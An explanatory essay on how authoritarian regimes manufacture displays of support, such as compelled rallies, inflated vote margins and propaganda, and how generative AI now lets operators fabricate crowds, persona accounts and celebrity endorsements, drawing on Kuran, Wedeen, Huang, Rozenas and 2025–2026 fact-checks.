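# Manufactured consensus as a signal of regime strength in the generative AI era

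## Displays of support, hidden opinions and generative AI

A display of support is any visible evidence that people back a regime, such as a lopsided vote, a crowded square or a page of friendly comments. Authoritarian governments have long spent money and effort producing this evidence themselves, even where most of the audience can see how they did it. Political scientists have tried to explain what the governments gain. Generative AI, software that makes text, images, sound or video on request, now lets almost anyone produce some of these displays for very little money.

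Two cases from 2026 show the difference in effort. In July the Nicaraguan government set out to fill the Plaza de la Fe in Managua for the anniversary of the 1979 Sandinista revolution. Olivares (2026), in *We're Being Forced to Attend*, collected accounts from four state employees ordered to go. Employees had to register with their national ID numbers, board a bus at a fixed meeting point and answer a roll call at the start and the end. That year each also had to bring a guest, whose name and ID number were added to the list. One employee had heard of a target of about 57,000 people. When a teacher's colleagues said they were ill, officials told them to bring their medication. The newspaper that ran the story works from exile and opposes the government, and the four witnesses use pseudonyms. However, the witnesses agree that attendance was compulsory and that employees had to bring guests.

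A video generator can show 57,000 people in a square without anyone being bused there. Something similar happened in January 2026, during weeks of protest against the Islamic Republic of Iran. DW's *Fact check* (2026) examined a clip of a huge crowd holding a large Iranian flag, which social media users had captioned in Hindi, Arabic and other languages as a pro-government demonstration. Many of the faces were indistinct, and at one point a person seemed to emerge from the flag. The government was also holding real rallies in those weeks, and the fact-checker Farhad Souzanchi told DW that the government supplied the placards and transport. DW did not identify who made the clip, which may have come from the government, a sympathiser or someone who wanted clicks.

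A regime is a ruler and the party, officials and security forces that keep the ruler in power. Manufactured consensus is a display of support that a regime or its backers staged, paid for, compelled or fabricated. The Managua rally fits this definition. The Iranian clip is certainly a synthetic display, meaning one made wholly or partly with generative AI, but it is manufactured consensus only if the regime or its backers made it. Real crowds are hard to interpret for a different reason, which is that they mix willing and unwilling participants. Young people and committed party supporters also went to the Managua square, and television viewers could not have told them apart from the clerks on the list.

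### The kinds of display

Votes are the most formal displays of support. Some rulers win by far more than they need to hold office, and when they do so to show that a challenge is futile, the practice is called supermajority signaling. Pressure at work can produce part of such a majority. Lincoln Daily News' *Phone calls, dismissal threats* reports that state employees in Venezuela faced threats of dismissal over voting in 2017, and that an employee of the state oil company PDVSA spoke of colleagues in tears because they did not know what to do.

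Rallies gather people where cameras can film them. In March 2022, thousands of people filled Moscow's Luzhniki stadium in support of the war in Ukraine, and state television broadcast the event live across Russia. According to ITV News' *Russians told to attend pro-war Vladimir Putin rally in Moscow* (2022), some Russians had heard they must attend or resign from their jobs.

Polls look more scientific than public displays of support, but fear can distort their results in a less obvious way, even when pollsters count every answer correctly. The Russian state pollster VTsIOM put support for the "military operation" at 71 percent. EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project that tracks Russian disinformation, doubted the figure because Russians have reason to be careful in any contact with the authorities, and more reason as repression tightens.

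The force of an endorsement depends on who gives it. Wedeen (2000), in *Ambiguities after Asad*, describes a case from Syria, which Hafiz al-Asad ruled from 1970 until his death in 2000. His younger brother Rif'at had tried to seize power in 1984. After Hafiz's funeral, one of Rif'at's sons went on television to disown his father and announced, "We have no father other than Hafiz al-Asad." Syrian viewers knew that the son had more reason than most to feel otherwise.

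Governments can add to online comment (posts, replies, shares and likes), and they can also reduce critical comment so that the supportive comment left looks like all there is. According to *Current and former government employees who support the opposition*, a report from the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), Venezuelan authorities have dismissed government employees for "liking" posts by the opposition leader María Corina Machado, or for writing words such as "fraud" about the 2024 election.

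### Why nobody knows what the others think

The economist Timur Kuran developed the standard vocabulary for this problem, most fully in his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). A person's private preference is what they would express without social pressure, and their public preference is what they convey to others. Kuran defines preference falsification as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference" (reproduced in Econlib's *The prevalence of preference falsification*). *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), an earlier article on revolutions, offers a practical test of private preference, which is the position someone would take in a secret ballot.

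The article also models why people falsify. Place political positions on a line from 0, the government's position, to 1, the opposition's. Someone with private preference x chooses the public preference y that makes the following sum as large as possible:

V = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|)

R is the gain or loss in a person's reputation, and it rises with the share of society that publicly takes the same side. N is the satisfaction of being honest, which falls as y moves away from x. Kuran leaves out any benefit from changing the government because one person's stand barely affects the result. He also assumes, for simplicity, that everyone ends up declaring either 0 or 1.

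The most committed opponent, for whom x = 1, gets N(1) from being honest and only N(0) from a complete lie. This person therefore supports the government in public whenever the reputational advantage of doing so is greater than N(1) − N(0). That advantage is largest when people expect nearly everyone else to support the government. If it is large enough to silence the most committed opponent, it also silences everyone with milder objections, because they lose less by lying. The whole population then declares support for the government, whether 90 percent or 10 percent privately approve.

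Two countries can have equally large displays of support even if their citizens' private opinions differ, and neither visitors nor residents can detect the difference by counting heads. Citizens know only their own private preferences for certain, and perhaps those of a few trusted friends. Kuran's main historical evidence is that even the best-informed people misjudged Iran before its revolution. In September 1977, sixteen months before Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi left the country, a CIA study found his position very secure. In June 1978 the Shah still thought the demonstrators were a fanatic fringe. Ayatollah Khomeini, who directed the revolution from exile, told close associates that spring that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. As late as December, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would admit him when his French visa ran out.

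Surprise is only indirect evidence of hidden opinion, though. Observers can also fail to predict a revolution because private opinion changed quickly or because soldiers unexpectedly refused to shoot. Kuran's model takes private preferences as given, so it cannot show how much of the surprise at the Iranian revolution came from old grievances surfacing and how much from new ones.

People also falsify their opinions in both directions. In The New Republic, a reviewer of the 1995 book recalled a Hungarian saying, a year after the fall of communism, "Today, you can't find a Communist anywhere." Some of the missing Communists had presumably never believed, while others probably still did and now hid it. People also hide their opinions where there is no secret police. Econlib reports that researchers interviewed 1,452 students at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan, and that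 88 percent said they had pretended to hold more progressive views than they did in order to get on socially or academically. The question asked whether they had ever done this, so the figure doesn't show how often students do it. They also risk a smaller penalty, such as a cold shoulder or a lower grade, than Nicaraguan employees, who fear losing the salary that pays the mortgage.

### Popularity and capacity

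A display of support can convey a regime's popularity, meaning that people like it, or its capacity, meaning that it can make people act as if they did. If everyone knows that people hide their opinions under pressure, a compelled rally is weak evidence of popularity, but it can still convey capacity.

Wedeen, a political scientist, came to the distinction by asking why the Syrian government spent scarce resources on rituals that were "transparently phony". Newspapers and television called Asad the father and the gallant knight. Citizens held up placards that together formed his face, and some signed oaths in blood. Wedeen argues that the rituals were meant to produce obedience and did not require belief. Syrians acted "as if" they revered their leader and saw each other doing it, which reminded them that the government could punish them without it having to do so. In Wedeen's view, the cult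 "was powerful, in part, because it was unbelievable", since more absurd performances showed more clearly that the regime could make most people comply.

Haifeng Huang, another political scientist, applied similar reasoning to China in a 2018 article. Crude, heavy-handed messages, which Huang calls "hard propaganda", may persuade hardly anyone. Chinese citizens often dislike and ridicule the state's flagship television news programme. But by imposing such messages on a whole society, a government shows that it has resources and organisation, and this may deter dissent.

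The Managua rally is an example. To fill the square, the government needed ministries and universities to pass on the order, supervisors to collect names, drivers to turn up, and employees to believe the threat behind it. Any of these steps could have failed, and if heads of department had quietly begun losing their lists, the square would have had gaps. A full square is therefore evidence that the chain of command still holds, and the people who came under duress are best placed to read that evidence. The rally shows them that the government can compel people only because they know attendance was forced, and for the same reason they cannot take it as proof of popularity. The rally is also what economists call a costly signal, because a government too weak to organise one could not easily copy it.

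One of the four employees, whom Olivares calls César, thought the government wanted both to "project strength" and to claim popular support before an election planned for 2027. It can send these two messages to different people at once. An employee on the bus learns about the government's capacity, while a television viewer who has never heard of the lists may take the same picture as a sign of popular support.

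The argument has limits. A rally of public employees demonstrates control over people on the state payroll, but is weaker evidence of control over market traders or the unemployed. The payroll can be large, though, and EUAA quotes an estimate of six to eight million people for Venezuela. Wedeen's evidence for Syria is also interpretive. Open coercion declined there in the 1990s while the cult flourished, as the theory would suggest, but the government had crushed the Muslim Brotherhood at Hama in 1982 and may have had fewer opponents left to jail. In 2011, after decades of outward compliance, Syrians rose in large numbers against Asad's son Bashar.

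### What generative AI changes

Generative AI most reduces the effort and expense of displays that reach their audience only through a screen. One person can now make a video of a crowd. An Instagram user told followers that she had made a video of Iranian protesters marching at night with AI tools. DW found that the post had drawn more than 60 million views, and that others had shared the video without any label. Her video showed opposition to the regime, but a regime's supporters can use the same tools. NewsMeter's *Fact Check* identified a comparable video of a crowd backing Nicolás Maduro after the United States had captured the Venezuelan president.

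For online comment, the bigger changes are in volume and variety. Older botnets (networks of automated accounts) simulated agreement by repeating the same message, which exposed them. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025) describes a successor, the AI swarm, in which many AI-run personas pose as separate people, coordinate with one another and adapt to replies, producing what the article calls "synthetic consensus". Schroeder and Badji (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale, though the components were improving fast and becoming easier to obtain.

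Generative AI has hardly made other displays easier to stage. It cannot bus real employees to a rally or provide a supervisor to take attendance, and officials could already invent vote totals and poll results without it. Synthetic material is also not always meant to deceive. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of Taiwan and India, documents many cases in which people used openly artificial AI content to shape how others saw a person or an event. A synthetic crowd can flatter a leader as a painted mural does, even when viewers know it is not real.

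### Audiences and outcomes

Four audiences watch these displays for different reasons. Citizens want to know whether others would support them if they objected. Officials, from army officers to heads of department, want to know whether the regime will last and whether loyalty is still the safe choice. Many of them helped stage the display, so they also know what went into it. The ruler wants to know how much of the support is real, but has made it dangerous for anyone to say. Kuran notes that on the eve of the French Revolution, Louis XVI regarded the middle class as his strongest base, yet it became the backbone of the revolt. Foreign governments, journalists and emigrants judge from a distance, often from pictures alone. The Hindi and Arabic captions on the Iranian flag video would have reached mostly people who could not go to the square to see for themselves.

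A display of support can deter opponents, who see it, conclude that resistance is hopeless and stay at home. To show this, a researcher would have to find that people exposed to a display are less willing to protest than similar people who were not, whatever either group thinks of the regime. A display can also deceive outside observers into believing the regime has more support than it does, which a researcher can establish only with an independent measure of that support. Either effect can occur without the other. For example, a resident of Tehran could laugh at the flag video and still stay indoors because of the armed men at the real rally.

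The third outcome is loss of credibility, in which audiences stop believing the display and may begin to doubt genuine ones. *Iran state media rally video draws online doubts* (Iran International, 2026) reports that in January 2026 social media users flagged as altered a video that Iranian state media had circulated to promote pro-government rallies. Real crowds also come under suspicion. In March 2026 a Threads user suggested that the people behind Donald Trump at a rally in Hebron, Kentucky, were AI-generated, because the phones held up in the audience did not show them. Payne (2026), in *Fact Check*, found that the people were real and that the phones, filming from a different angle, had captured the white wall above the crowd.

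## How huge majorities and mass rallies signal strength

### Why a safe majority is not enough

A ruler who is sure of winning an election could stop at 55 percent and save the money, but many spend more to win 80 or 90 percent. The best-known explanation comes from Mexico, where the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), under that name and two earlier ones, held the presidency from 1929 to 2000. In *Voting for Autocracy* (2006), Magaloni argues that the PRI sought huge margins more because of its own politicians than because of its opponents. In the party's golden years, she notes, the most serious threats came from insiders who broke away and ran for president against it, such as Juan Andreu Almazán in 1940 and Ezequiel Padilla in 1946.

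Insiders can judge from the party's usual margin whether they could win by leaving. Suppose a minister passed over for the nomination could unite every opposition voter behind a breakaway candidacy. If the PRI normally wins 55 percent of the vote, the minister must also take just over 5 points from the party. If it normally wins 85 percent, the minister must take more than 35. Magaloni argues that the PRI therefore worked to look invincible, and even raised public spending before elections that nobody expected it to lose. A two-thirds majority in Congress also let the PRI amend the constitution without other parties' votes, which helps explain why it wanted seats but not why it wanted such large majorities for its presidents.

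The political scientist Barbara Geddes extended the idea to autocracies in general. In a 2006 paper, summarised in Rozenas's *Forcing Consent* (2013), she argued that elections deter challengers, including army officers, by showing that the incumbent is popular and has resources. An officer who overthrows a popular leader will be less popular than the leader was, and so more exposed to the next coup. Geddes also estimated that about 26 percent of non-democratic regimes avoid direct national elections. Rozenas thinks they do so because an election can go wrong and set off the protests it was supposed to prevent.

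Simpser, in *Why Governments and Parties Manipulate Elections* (2013), asks why parties cheat in elections they cannot lose. Manipulation is excessive when it adds far more votes than the party needs, and blatant when the party makes little effort to hide it. A party that cared only about taking office would cheat quietly and mainly in close races. But in an earlier abstract, reproduced in The Dish's *Rigging The Vote* (2010), Simpser reports that many of the parties that manipulate elections win them by overwhelming margins, and that some cheat when the result is scarcely in doubt.

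Simpser argues that cheating does more than add votes, provided people notice it. When bureaucrats, union leaders and businesspeople see a party cheat on a grand scale and get away with it, they conclude that the party will stay in power for a long time. A firm might then stop funding the opposition, or a union might call off a strike.

Overwhelming margins may not be intended to signal strength. A ruler without reliable polls may rig more votes than needed out of caution, and local officials may compete to report the highest figure. Caution does not explain blatant fraud well, because a cautious ruler would still try to hide it. Competition among officials is harder to rule out, since they have reason to let their superiors see the fraud.

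### What people can learn from a rigged result

Most citizens of such countries know that the vote was neither free nor fair, so it is odd that they should learn anything from it. Rozenas offers a model in which the public discounts the official result without ignoring it. Let θ be the share of people who really support the ruler. Let r be the probability that an opponent votes for the ruler anyway, whether out of fear, for a bribe or because the better candidates are in jail. In a large electorate the ruler's share of the vote is then

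y = θ + r(1 − θ)

up to a ceiling that depends on how well the opposition has organised. Anyone who can judge r can work backwards, because θ = (y − r)/(1 − r). Suppose that pressure turns half of all opponents, so that r = 0.5. An official 80 percent then implies real support of 60 percent, while an official 55 percent implies real support of only 10. Where everybody expects pressure, a modest victory looks like a defeat, and a ruler has to win big merely to seem fairly popular.

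Pressure also makes any given result less impressive. With r = 0.75, the same 80 percent implies real support of 20 percent. At r = 1 everyone votes for the ruler whatever they think, so the result carries no information about popularity. From this trade-off, Rozenas predicts that a ruler whom people already believe to be popular has little to gain from a revealing vote and can repress heavily to avoid surprises, while a ruler whose popularity they doubt must allow a freer vote to change anyone's mind.

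The model assumes that everyone can see how much pressure the government used. In practice people have to guess, and citizens who put r at 0.5 will reach very different conclusions from those who put it at 0.75. Rozenas tests the theory with records of political arrests in the Soviet Union and finds that even single-party elections, which gave voters no choice, reduced expressions of anti-government sentiment. Arrests are an indirect measure, since they depend on how active the police were as well as on how many people complained.

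### A display that weak regimes cannot afford

Rozenas writes about popularity. The argument about capacity follows a different logic, which economists apply to many costly signals. Suppose being seen as strong is worth 5 to a regime, in whatever units the ruler cares about. A mass rally costs a strong regime 2, because its ministries pass on orders and its employees obey them. The same rally costs a weak regime 8, because it has to pay people much more, or threaten them much harder, to get them to attend.

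The strong regime gains 5 − 2 = 3 by staging the rally. The weak regime would end up at 5 − 8 = −3, so it does better to stay quiet. Strong and weak regimes therefore behave differently, which economists call separating, and an audience that sees a full square is right to infer strength. The general condition is

cost to a strong regime < value of looking strong < cost to a weak regime

Audiences can also learn from a missing rally. Once people expect strong regimes to fill the square every July, an empty square looks like weakness. Similarly, a ruler who has been winning 90 percent of the vote will find it awkward to announce 70 percent.

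If the value of looking strong rises above 8, the condition fails even though the costs haven't changed. A ruler who fears a coup next month might put the value at 9. The weak regime then gains 1 from the rally and the strong one gains 7, so both stage it, and the audience can no longer tell them apart. Economists call this pooling. Little (2017) describes models in which weaker regimes manipulate more than they otherwise would to pool with stronger ones and hide their weakness. Cheap fabrication can also break the condition by lowering the weak regime's cost from 8 to below 5, the original value of looking strong.

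Regimes repeat their rallies partly because their strength changes and they have to prove it again. Wedeen's work on Syria suggests another reason, which the numbers don't capture. Syrians in the 1990s hardly needed to be told that Asad's government was strong, but each time they acted "as if" they revered him, they put pressure on one another to do the same. On this view, repeated displays can keep people obedient even when people learn nothing new from them.

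### Propaganda that does not persuade

In "Propaganda as Signaling" (2015), Huang used a survey to test the argument that propaganda can show a government's capacity without persuading anyone.

The evidence comes from a survey of students at a Chinese university about their compulsory political education courses. Abandoned Footnotes' *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), a blog post named after Huang's article, describes the survey. Students generally regard the courses as a nuisance, and only 8.0 percent said they had studied for them even somewhat actively. The rest half-listened, crammed before the exam or skipped classes. Huang measured exposure by testing how much of the content each student could recall, then compared students of similar academic standing, family income and Communist Party membership.

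Students who remembered more from the courses were more likely to believe that the regime was strong in maintaining social control, and less willing to take part in political dissent. They were no more satisfied with China's system of government, though satisfaction should also have risen if the courses had worked by persuasion.

But Huang did not assign exposure at random, so something else may explain both the recall and the caution. Diligent students, for example, may both memorise what they are told and avoid trouble. Huang argues that, because the comparison holds academic standing constant, the remaining differences in recall come from varying incentives and random, idiosyncratic reasons. This control deals with ability better than with temperament, since students with the same grades can differ in how timid they are.

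Students may also have given safe answers. But students who were hiding their opinions from the researchers would probably have claimed to be satisfied with the government as well, and those with better recall did not. Abandoned Footnotes, which is sympathetic to the theory, also objects that it isn't clear why remembering the content should make anyone think the government strong, since all the students knew the courses were compulsory, including those who slept through them. Huang's later experiment on Chinese citizens, from 2018, avoids self-selection by assigning the messages at random.

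In *Propaganda in Autocracies*, Huang (2024) reviews a book by Erin Baggott Carter and Brett Carter, who collected over eight million articles from state-run newspapers in 59 countries. Regimes that face no meaningful elections print the most extravagant praise, and their state newspapers favour them about four times as heavily as Fox News favours Republicans. Regimes that do face electoral constraints print more neutral and believable news. The Carters argue that these constraints lead governments to choose persuasion. Huang suspects that the ruler's power explains both the constraints and the propaganda, because a ruler who dominates everyone can ignore elections and also impose absurd newspapers. That reading fits the separating condition, since it implies that only strong rulers can get away with absurd propaganda.

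Wedeen's claim that the Asad cult was powerful partly because nobody could believe it has some experimental support from China. In *Twisted tongue*, Yang and Zhu (2025) surveyed 3,314 people in December 2022, just after the government abandoned its strict COVID restrictions. Some respondents read two heavy-handed official texts, the first demanding unwavering commitment to the restrictions and the second ordering the country to reopen. They were less willing to join a hypothetical protest against a local lockdown than people who had read an item about the Moon and planets, by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale. People who read only the order to reopen showed no clear change. Yang and Zhu suggest that a government which contradicts itself without embarrassment shows how completely it dominates public discussion. The effect is small, and the order to reopen also made people think that protest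 against local officials was more justified, so heavy-handed language could both deter protest and make it seem more justified.

### When governments call people into the street

Rallies test whether a government can make people act in person. Hellmeier and Weidmann (2019), in *Pulling the Strings?*, explain why they are difficult to stage. Many supporters would rather leave attendance to others, so governments pay them, threaten them or use affiliated youth groups. In Syria the authorities sent mass text messages and closed schools so that children would attend. Governments also have to control the crowd. At a Malay rally in 2015, Malaysian security forces used tear gas on government supporters to stop ethnic violence. Afterwards the organisers may expect jobs or money for their loyalty.

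The largest cost may be the risk of a poor turnout. Hellmeier and Weidmann observe that a ruler who calls for a huge crowd and gets a small one reveals weakness and may encourage the opposition. This risk accounts for much of the weak regime's cost of 8.

To find out when governments risk holding rallies, Hellmeier and Weidmann used a database of public gatherings of at least 25 people, compiled from the reports of two news agencies and the BBC's monitoring service. It contains 2,117 pro-government rallies in 73 authoritarian countries between 2003 and 2015, and about seven times as many anti-government protests. Rallies were more likely during large protests at home or in the region, when the risk of a coup was high, and before elections. About a third of the rallies coincided with an anti-government demonstration in the same locality, and pro-government crowds injured people more often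 than protesters did.

Those figures fit the idea that rulers use rallies to impress challengers. They also show that many rallies keep protesters away more crudely, by occupying the square or attacking the people in it, rather than by signalling strength. The database records when rallies happen but doesn't measure what anyone concluded from them, and journalists working for international agencies will have missed many small provincial events.

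If governments hold rallies mostly when they feel threatened, an informed observer can also read a rally as a sign of the threat. Hellmeier and Weidmann expect rallies mainly from regimes that face a serious challenge but are still strong enough to bear the costs. If they are right, a huge crowd is good evidence that the regime hasn't collapsed but rather poor evidence that it is secure.

How people interpret a rally also depends on why the crowd attended. For *Can pro-government rallies actually weaken autocrats?*, Gorelik ran survey experiments in Belarus and Russia, telling some respondents that employers had forced people to attend or that participants had received rewards. This information could lower people's estimates of the regime's popularity, and workplace coercion lowered them most. In Russia, the effect was larger among the regime's supporters, especially moderate ones, than among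 its opponents, who presumably already rated Putin's popularity low.

*Institutional Foundation of Countermobilization*, a study of pro-government groups in Hong Kong, likewise argues that a counter-rally must seem somewhat authentic to be a credible display of power. Wedeen seems to disagree. But Gorelik measured perceived popularity, and people who learn that a factory sent its workers to a rally may think the president is less popular but still as powerful. To settle the matter, a researcher would have to ask the same respondents about both the president's popularity and the president's power.

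### Strength or fear

Scholars disagree about whether blatant fraud comes from strong rulers or frightened ones. In Simpser's theory, rulers use it to look strong. According to Rozenas, Geddes thought that leaders restrict competition when they doubt they could win a fair vote. Rozenas instead predicts that popular autocrats hold more repressive elections than unpopular ones. Higashijima argues in *The Dictator’s Dilemma at the Ballot Box* that rulers face a trade-off. A manipulated election loses many of its benefits, including its value as a sign of support, while a transparent one is hard to win by a wide margin. Rulers who can mobilise real support, for example by distributing money, have less need for blatant fraud.

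These positions are easier to reconcile if the audience already has a good idea of the ruler's popularity. People who know that real support is near 40 percent will not take an invented 90 percent as proof of popularity. They may still conclude that resistance is hopeless if they also expect soldiers and officials to go along with the invention. If they have begun to doubt that, the same 90 percent can look like a sign of panic. Unlike an unremarkable 60 percent, it can also give millions of people the same grievance at the same time.

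In Belarus's August 2020 election, the election commission gave Alexander Lukashenko, president since 1994, 80.1 percent of the vote and the opposition candidate Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya 10.1 percent, according to DFRLab's *Belarus election* (2020). Activists had prepared to check the count. Golos, an online platform, invited voters to send in photographs of their ballots, and volunteers collected the official result sheets that polling stations had posted. TUT.BY's *Golos platform presents the final report on the presidential election* (2020) gives Lukashenko 61.7 percent on the official sheets from 1,310 of the country's 5,767 polling stations. This isn't a national estimate, because the stations that posted their sheets may have been more honest than the rest.

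Sheets from 432 of Minsk's 731 stations added up to 132,941 votes for Tsikhanouskaya, more than the 126,861 the commission credited her with in the whole city, so the discrepancy doesn't depend on which stations took part. Motolko Help's *Study* reported a later estimate by Pavel Liber, the developer of Golos, that put her at 56 percent nationally and Lukashenko at 34. That estimate assumed a turnout of 78 percent, so it is less secure than the Minsk arithmetic.

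FIDH's *Post-election violence in Belarus* (2020) reports that large protests broke out after the official exit poll gave Lukashenko a landslide. Euromaidan Press' *Statistics don't lie* (2020) estimates that marches in support of Tsikhanouskaya a week later drew 500,000 people across the country. A rally for Lukashenko in Minsk drew between 13,000 and 31,000, although the authorities bused in state employees from the regions. These figures compare one city with a whole country, and the outlet was critical of Lukashenko, but the rally still had the poor turnout that Hellmeier and Weidmann warn about.

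The announced landslide had not convinced voters who wanted change that they were alone. More than 1.2 million voters had registered on Golos, equal to over a fifth of the official turnout, and many others had stood in long queues with people who had clearly come to vote for change. It is less clear that the 80 percent figure caused the protests. Tsikhanouskaya's supporters might also have marched against an announced 60 percent, though they would have found that figure harder to disprove.

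Lukashenko still stayed in power. Magaloni argues in *The Game of Electoral Fraud and the Ousting of Authoritarian Rule* that mass disobedience can force out an autocrat who has far more guns than the opposition, because it splits the state apparatus and the armed forces defect. FIDH reports that police sided with protesters in some places, but most of the security forces stayed loyal. The official result had badly misstated the regime's popularity, but its capacity was real. The government proved this with arrests and beatings, which harmed it far more than an accepted election would have.

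Tanzania's election on 29 October 2025 was more extreme. The authorities barred key opposition figures from running and then declared President Samia Suluhu Hassan the winner with 98 percent of the vote, as AFP's *More than 500 killed in Tanzania poll violence* (2026) reports. The main opposition parties boycotted the election. This comes close to Rozenas's limiting case of r = 1, where the winner's share gives no information about popularity. A parallel count could not have measured support for candidates who were not on the ballot.

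Protests began on polling day, according to JURIST's *Tanzania election protests led to ‘brazen’ state crackdown and should be investigated* (2026), so the 98 percent result, announced later, cannot have started them. The exclusion of rivals is the likelier cause. Security forces suppressed several days of unrest, and official and independent death tolls differ. Human Rights Watch's *Missed Opportunity on Tanzania Election Violence* (2026) notes that a commission appointed by Hassan documented 518 deaths in 11 regions and that the government has not published the commission's full report. Western diplomats estimated between 1,000 and 2,000 deaths, and opposition and religious groups spoke of thousands. The commission's chair, the retired chief justice Mohamed Chande Othman, said the true number was probably higher than 518 because some families had buried their relatives without taking them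 to a morgue, DW (2026) reports.

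## How generative AI produces displays of support

### Paid commenters before AI

A government that wanted friendly comments online used to need people to write them. The best-known example is China's paid commenters, nicknamed the "50-cent party" after a supposed fee per post. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) found that they mostly left critics alone and praised the country and its history, which drew attention away from awkward subjects.

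Before generative AI, labour limited what operations that faked public support could do. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek et al., 2026) describes a trade-off between posting in volume and avoiding detection. Reused templates exposed large operations, as they had exposed older botnets, and rewording each post by hand took longer.

A large volume of posts doesn't guarantee many readers. In 2016 the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake accounts for the state, posted heavily on Twitter. According to *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, one percent of users saw 70 percent of that content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Generative AI makes such posts almost free to write, but does much less to increase their readership.

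### Invented people

A persona account is a social media profile for someone who does not exist. The operator gives a language model a short description of the character and a post to answer, and the model writes a reply in that character's voice. Other software can generate an image of the character's face or a video of the character talking.

Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, tested whether political propaganda can be automated on ordinary hardware, without a large company's servers, where the provider could notice the misuse. Four small models each played eight political characters, such as a sarcastic far-right one, in 180 discussions taken from Reddit. In each character, each model replied once to the original post and once to the comment that the poster had picked as the best answer, for 11,520 replies in all. Another copy of one of the models then scored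 how well each reply fitted its character, so no human took part in writing or checking. The models kept to their characters and became more extreme when they had to answer a counter-argument. However, using a model to score replies from similar models is a lenient test, and the experiment didn't measure whether real readers would believe the characters or agree with them.

Text is only part of the cost of a campaign, as Schroeder and Badji point out. Operators also need accounts that platforms don't close and an audience that reads them. In India, where labour is cheap, operators kept paying people to post and used AI only for the wording. An Indian influencer interviewed for *Generative Propaganda* said that ChatGPT's captions had more variety than a hired writer's, and that without variety "people will point it out" as paid content. *Generative Propaganda* calls this practice AIPasta,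 after "copypasta", which means pasting the same text many times. It cites an experiment in which people were more likely to mistake AIPasta than copypasta for a real consensus.

Language errors can expose fake personas. Taiwanese fact-checkers used to spot mainland Chinese operations by mistakes in converting simplified characters to traditional ones, which AI has made easier to avoid. Models still do worse in many African languages than in English, but Schroeder and Badji note that software for detecting fake accounts is also weaker in those languages, so their speakers are not necessarily better protected.

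The largest documented set of political personas in 2026 supported a sitting president. The Star's *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, counted at least 304 TikTok accounts with AI-generated people praising Donald Trump before the midterm elections. Researchers found about twenty more on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube. Some accounts had more than 35,000 followers, and some posts had more than 500,000 views. Trump reposted content from at least one of the accounts, whose avatar made unfounded claims about the governor of California.

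A co-founder of Doublespeed, a company that sells synthetic influencers to advertisers, estimated that each post cost between $1 and $3 to generate. One account that the Times followed had put out 37 videos. If all 304 accounts had posted as many, the network would have made about 11,000 videos for roughly $11,000 to $34,000. This rough total relies on a vendor's estimate and leaves out the cost of running the accounts, but a single wealthy supporter could afford it.

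The work was careless. Female avatars with different hair colours spoke the same sentence at a racetrack, a stadium and a basketball court. Captions misspelled "president", and at least 13 accounts shared the same ungrammatical biography. The platinum-blond avatar spoke with a heavy foreign accent in her first two posts and with an American accent the next day. Researchers still judged from the comments that many users took the avatars for real people, although bots may have written some of them.

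### Invented endorsements

To fabricate an endorsement, an operator needs recordings of a famous person and a script or lyrics. The best-known examples praise Captain Ibrahim Traoré, who took power in Burkina Faso in a coup in September 2022. In one popular video, an AI-generated R. Kelly sits at a piano and prays for "a soldier in a holy fight". AFP's *Fake AI videos of R. Kelly, pope spread cult of Burkina junta* (2025) also describes fake endorsements from Pope Leo XIV, Beyoncé and Justin Bieber.

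New Lines Magazine's *Africa's AI Strongmen* analysed 560 videos on five YouTube channels found by searching for Traoré's name. The ten most popular videos on each channel had more than 5.2 million views in total. It also examined 45 TikTok accounts, of which 15 featured Traoré and 30 featured the two rival generals in Sudan's civil war. Because the TikTok sample includes the generals, the 144 million views of its 100 most-watched videos cannot be credited to Traoré alone. More than 26 million people watched and shared a speech about Africa's minerals that Traoré never gave.

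Some of these displays are easy to expose. Several channels set the same lyrics to different tunes, and a celebrity can deny having sung them. *Generative Propaganda* reports that Eve Chiu, who heads the Taiwan FactCheck Center, knew a clip of an American politician backing a Taiwanese party was fake because newspapers around the world would have covered a real one.

Learning that a clip is fake doesn't always matter to viewers. "If this is AI, then let AI lead us," one wrote under the minerals speech. John Mutuma, a law student in Nairobi, told New Lines that the clips "speak to a truth I feel inside" even if they are not real. Once exposed, the fake Beyoncé clip is no longer evidence that she admires Traoré, but for Mutuma it works as a song about Traoré would, and sharing it is still a sincere display of his support.

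### Invented and enlarged crowds

Generative AI can make a video of a crowd from only a written description of the scene. *TikTok polarization industry*, published in January 2026 by the Spanish fact-checking foundation Maldita.es, describes 550 TikTok accounts that posted more than 5,800 AI-generated videos of protests and marches set in 18 countries. The videos had over 89 million views, an average of about 15,000 each, though a few reached four million. One person who ran several of the accounts said that free allowances on a video generator were enough to make 500 or 600 videos.

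These videos often contain visual glitches. Full Fact's *AI-generated protest video shared thousands of times online* (2026) used such glitches to identify a video of people marching with Union Jacks and St George's Cross flags as synthetic. Glitches become rarer as generators improve, but a lack of other evidence is a more lasting weakness, because a real march through a city centre should also leave traces such as road closures and footage from passers-by.

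An operator can also take a photograph of a real rally and use an AI image editor to fill gaps in the crowd or extend it beyond the edge of the frame. The square, the speaker and many of the faces are genuine, and news coverage confirms that a rally took place. A fact-checker therefore has to show that the crowd was smaller, usually by finding another picture taken at the same moment.

Generative AI also lets propagandists mix real and invented material more freely. *Inside the AI-driven propaganda elevating Burkina Faso's leader, Ibrahim Traore*, by the West African fact-checkers at Dubawa, describes TikTok clips that combined Traoré's speeches with scenes of him addressing crowds in Western capitals. On 30 April 2025 tens of thousands of people rallied for Traoré in Ouagadougou, the capital, as did others in Ghana, Nigeria, Jamaica and London. ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa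 Command publishes, reports that AI images also showed demonstrations in Nairobi, Kampala, Harare and Times Square that never happened. Someone who checked the London rally and found it was real might well have believed the Nairobi one was too.

Producing displays of support often doesn't require AI. *French protests spark wave of fake content and online disinformation* (Kliszcz, 2026) reports that some misleading posts about the protests that spread across France in October 2026 used old footage.

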